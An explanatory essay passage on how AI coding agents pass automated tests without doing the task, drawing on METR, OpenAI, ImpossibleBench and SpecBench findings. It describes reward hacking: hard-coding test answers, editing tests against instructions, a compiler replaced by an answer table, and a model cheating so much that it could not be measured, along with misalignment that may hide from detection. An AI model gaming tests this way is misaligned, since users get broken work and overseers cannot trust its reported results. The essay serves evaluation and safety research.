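Letting staff overrule a score can also protect a bad tool from criticism, an objection closely associated with Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy. An agency can answer every complaint about its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, even if that person has no time to think or no information beyond the score. When an error comes to light, the agency can blame the employee for missing it. Optum similarly appealed to doctors' expertise when defending its cost score, although the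 doctors at the hospital in the study had corrected very little of the bias.

The objection has less force in Allegheny, where staff dismissed about a third of the calls labelled mandatory and could check the records. The Colorado trial tested staff and the tool together, which is much better evidence of a safeguard than a written policy. But staff can't change what the score predicts, even if they can dismiss a call that scores 19. If removal turns out to be a poor proxy for harm, the county will have to choose another target, however well its staff handle individual calls.

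## AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and editing files. Staff who screen child-abuse calls can check a risk score against the caller's account and the family's records, but a developer who asks an agent for a database engine may get back tens of thousands of lines of code, more than she can read. So she relies on automated tests, and the company that built the agent probably used similar tests to train it. The tests become the objective, and an agent can sometimes pass them with software that doesn't work.

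### Why tests became the objective

To train a model by reward, developers have it attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This takes far more scores than people could give by hand. Tests can supply them, because programmers already write tests to check their own work and a computer can rerun them quickly without anyone reading the code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the same reasons in its *Research Update* (2025) for using tests in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which companies compare their models.

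Suppose a shop owner wants a function that adds 20 percent tax to a price. One test checks that £50 becomes £60, and another that £100 becomes £120. A function that multiplies the price by 1.2 passes both tests, but so does one that contains only those two answers and fails at every other price. The second function is a small case of reward hacking, because it passes the tests without doing what the shop owner wanted.

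The problem is older than AI agents that write software. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

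### Code that passed the tests but wasn't good enough to use

In open-source software projects, maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the shared code. Researchers can use these decisions as a second standard, alongside the tests.

In METR's 2025 study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those programmers had written, and its code passed them in 38 percent of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none fit to merge as it stood.

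Only 4 of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, all four would fall short about one time in sixteen, so the headline result is weak evidence. The faults METR found are more informative. One of the four did not do its main job correctly, all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers took, so the agent had done much useful work.

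METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with four active maintainers, who make these decisions in their own projects. The maintainers came from three of the 12 Python projects that supply the 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

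The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68 percent of them. METR adjusted the maintainers' scores for the models by dividing them by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34 percent of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

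The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. They may have been more lenient with the human patches, since those were already part of the project and maintainers could have recognised some of them. If so, the adjusted gap is slightly too large.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other code. They rejected others for poor quality, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. A user who runs a program once may not care about code quality, but maintainers have to read and change the code for years. Ease of maintenance is an objective the tests omit, and it matters over a longer period than any test covers.

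METR's result suggests that an agent that scores 60 percent on such a benchmark can't necessarily resolve 60 percent of a project's problems unaided. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and clearer instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

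### Correct code that fails the tests

METR mainly examined patches that had passed, so it was looking for tests that were too lax. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, including many tests that were too strict.

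In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they required one particular solution. One set of tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a patch that solved the problem but used another name would fail. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three. Another 5.1 percent had assorted flaws.

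About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. Scores much above 84 percent would partly reflect lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI also found evidence of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it recalled, in its written reasoning, which version of the software had introduced a feature that the tests required but the description didn't. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which were on the public internet when developers collected training data.

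OpenAI sells coding models, so it had a reason to blame the benchmark for their failures. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported similar problems with it. It explained that programmers write the tests in a patch to check that particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions.

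METR's maintainers found far fewer overly strict tests than OpenAI did. They reviewed a small number of failed patches, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those problems. Differences in method help reconcile the two findings. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests would tend to be more common among such problems. OpenAI also checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether they had, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults.

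Making a benchmark's tests stricter or looser overall won't fix it, because the same benchmark can both accept bad patches and reject good ones. Tests that required a project's preferred structure would block some of the patches that maintainers dislike, but they would also reject more patches that solve the problem another way.

### How often agents cheat

A patch with poor documentation is unfinished. Some agents go further and get around the tests, and researchers have used several methods to measure how often this happens.

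METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. The behavior was more than 43 times as common on a set of harder research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program. Their difficulty, or the different software around the model, could also explain the gap.

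It is often hard to tell whether a passing solution is a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written description of the task, which made it impossible to pass honestly. For instance, if the description implies that a function should return 2, the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any pass meant that a model had disobeyed.

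GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer had been changed, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with one answer changed. This may be partly because the models had no tools for the puzzles, since most models cheated more when Zhong and colleagues gave them tools. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

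These rates show what an agent tends to do after it fails to pass the tests honestly, not how often it cheats in everyday work, where most tasks can be done honestly. Honest attempts also fail in real projects, because programmers write faulty tests, and OpenAI found that benchmark makers do too.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used a measure that also works for tasks with an honest solution. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system, along with tests of each feature. They kept back a second set of tests that combine the same features. A database agent might see one test for joining two tables and another for grouping the results, while a hidden test does both in one query. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

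Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

The task description already requires everything in the hidden tests, so software that met it would have no gap between its visible and hidden test scores. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden scores were often much lower. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task, and the gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code.

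In the most extreme case, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It instead produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the agent's attempts already had a real compiler from an earlier step, which had passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software selected the table because its visible score was higher. The theorem on incomplete objectives gives reason to expect this from a search that counts only the visible score.

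Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database that passed all of its visible tests passed only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The customer gets a faulty database whether or not the agent cheated, and a rule against cheating would not have helped here because the agent broke no rule.

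This also helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about stronger models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. A more capable model is better at making the parts of a program fit together, and probably also better at finding ways to pass a test that can't be passed honestly.

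### An estimate of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR summarises them in a *time-horizon estimate*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to these times, and finds the time at which the predicted rate is 50 percent.

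In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its usual software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. The estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time-horizon estimate | 95% confidence interval |
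|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails four. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 33 percent if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is therefore below 16 hours under the first two methods and above 16 hours under the third. METR has few or no tasks longer than that, so the third estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

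How to count cheated attempts depends on whether the goal is to decide if the model's work can be relied on or to measure what the model can do. Counting them as successes serves neither goal. A company deciding whether to rely on the model should count them as failures, because it doesn't get the work it asked for. A cheated attempt reveals little about what the model can do, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding those attempts is then the natural choice, but in this case it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

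METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI provided those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

The choice of grader can matter as much as how cheating is handled. In its study with maintainers, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise because the benchmark contains few long tasks, but METR is confident that the test-based estimate is much too high.

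### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Cheating on coding tests would matter more if models that learned to cheat in training also behaved worse elsewhere. In a 2024 experiment cited by Zhong and colleagues, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on simple tasks that were easy to game. The models went on to game more complex tasks, and sometimes altered the program that set their reward. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which models given extra training with rewards used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for models without that training.

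*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic, links reward hacking in the kind of training that companies use for their products to emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour well outside the tasks a model was trained on. One remedy researchers have tested is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training to try to make it behave better in use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites the Anthropic study, argues that common interventions can instead hide the misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer who never tested the model in those contexts would conclude that the remedy had worked.

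METR might similarly become more concerned if a model later than GPT-5.6 Sol cheated much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour.

### What instructions, better tests and reviewers achieve

The easiest remedy is to change the agent's instructions. Zhong and colleagues compared instructions ranging from "pass all tests" to an order to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In a separate experiment, they let models end the task and ask for a person. The table shows how often models passed tasks that were impossible because their tests contradicted each other.

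| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench tasks | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

Instructions nearly solved the problem for GPT-5 on short puzzles but did little on larger projects. The option to stop worked much better on those projects, though it had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It may help because, without that option, an agent has to keep submitting code after finding that the task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues normally allowed up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure. Compared with allowing a single submission, this setup raised the average success rate on the ordinary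 tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks, where honest programmers also use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. It reduced cheating mainly in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that usually cheated by editing the tests.

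Writing better tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no signal that it matters. If the agent can't make the parts work together, it will mostly satisfy the extra tests piecemeal.

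A second AI model can also check a record of the agent's actions for cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried two models, which caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short puzzles. On the larger projects, the weaker model caught 42 to 50 percent and the stronger one 57 to 65 percent.

Human reviewers notice things that tests miss, as the maintainers in METR's study did, but they are expensive and they disagree. The same maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. Reviewing the tests instead of the code can also miss flaws. When OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems, but the 500 they kept still included about 82 that the later audit found to be flawed.

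A developer who can't do that much checking could copy SpecBench's design, showing the agent some tests and keeping others for a final check. This would probably have caught the compiler that was only a table of answers. The method works only while the hidden tests stay out of the agent's objective. If she sends the agent back to work each time a hidden test fails, or picks the best of a hundred attempts by their scores on the hidden tests, she is optimising for those tests as well and will eventually need new ones.
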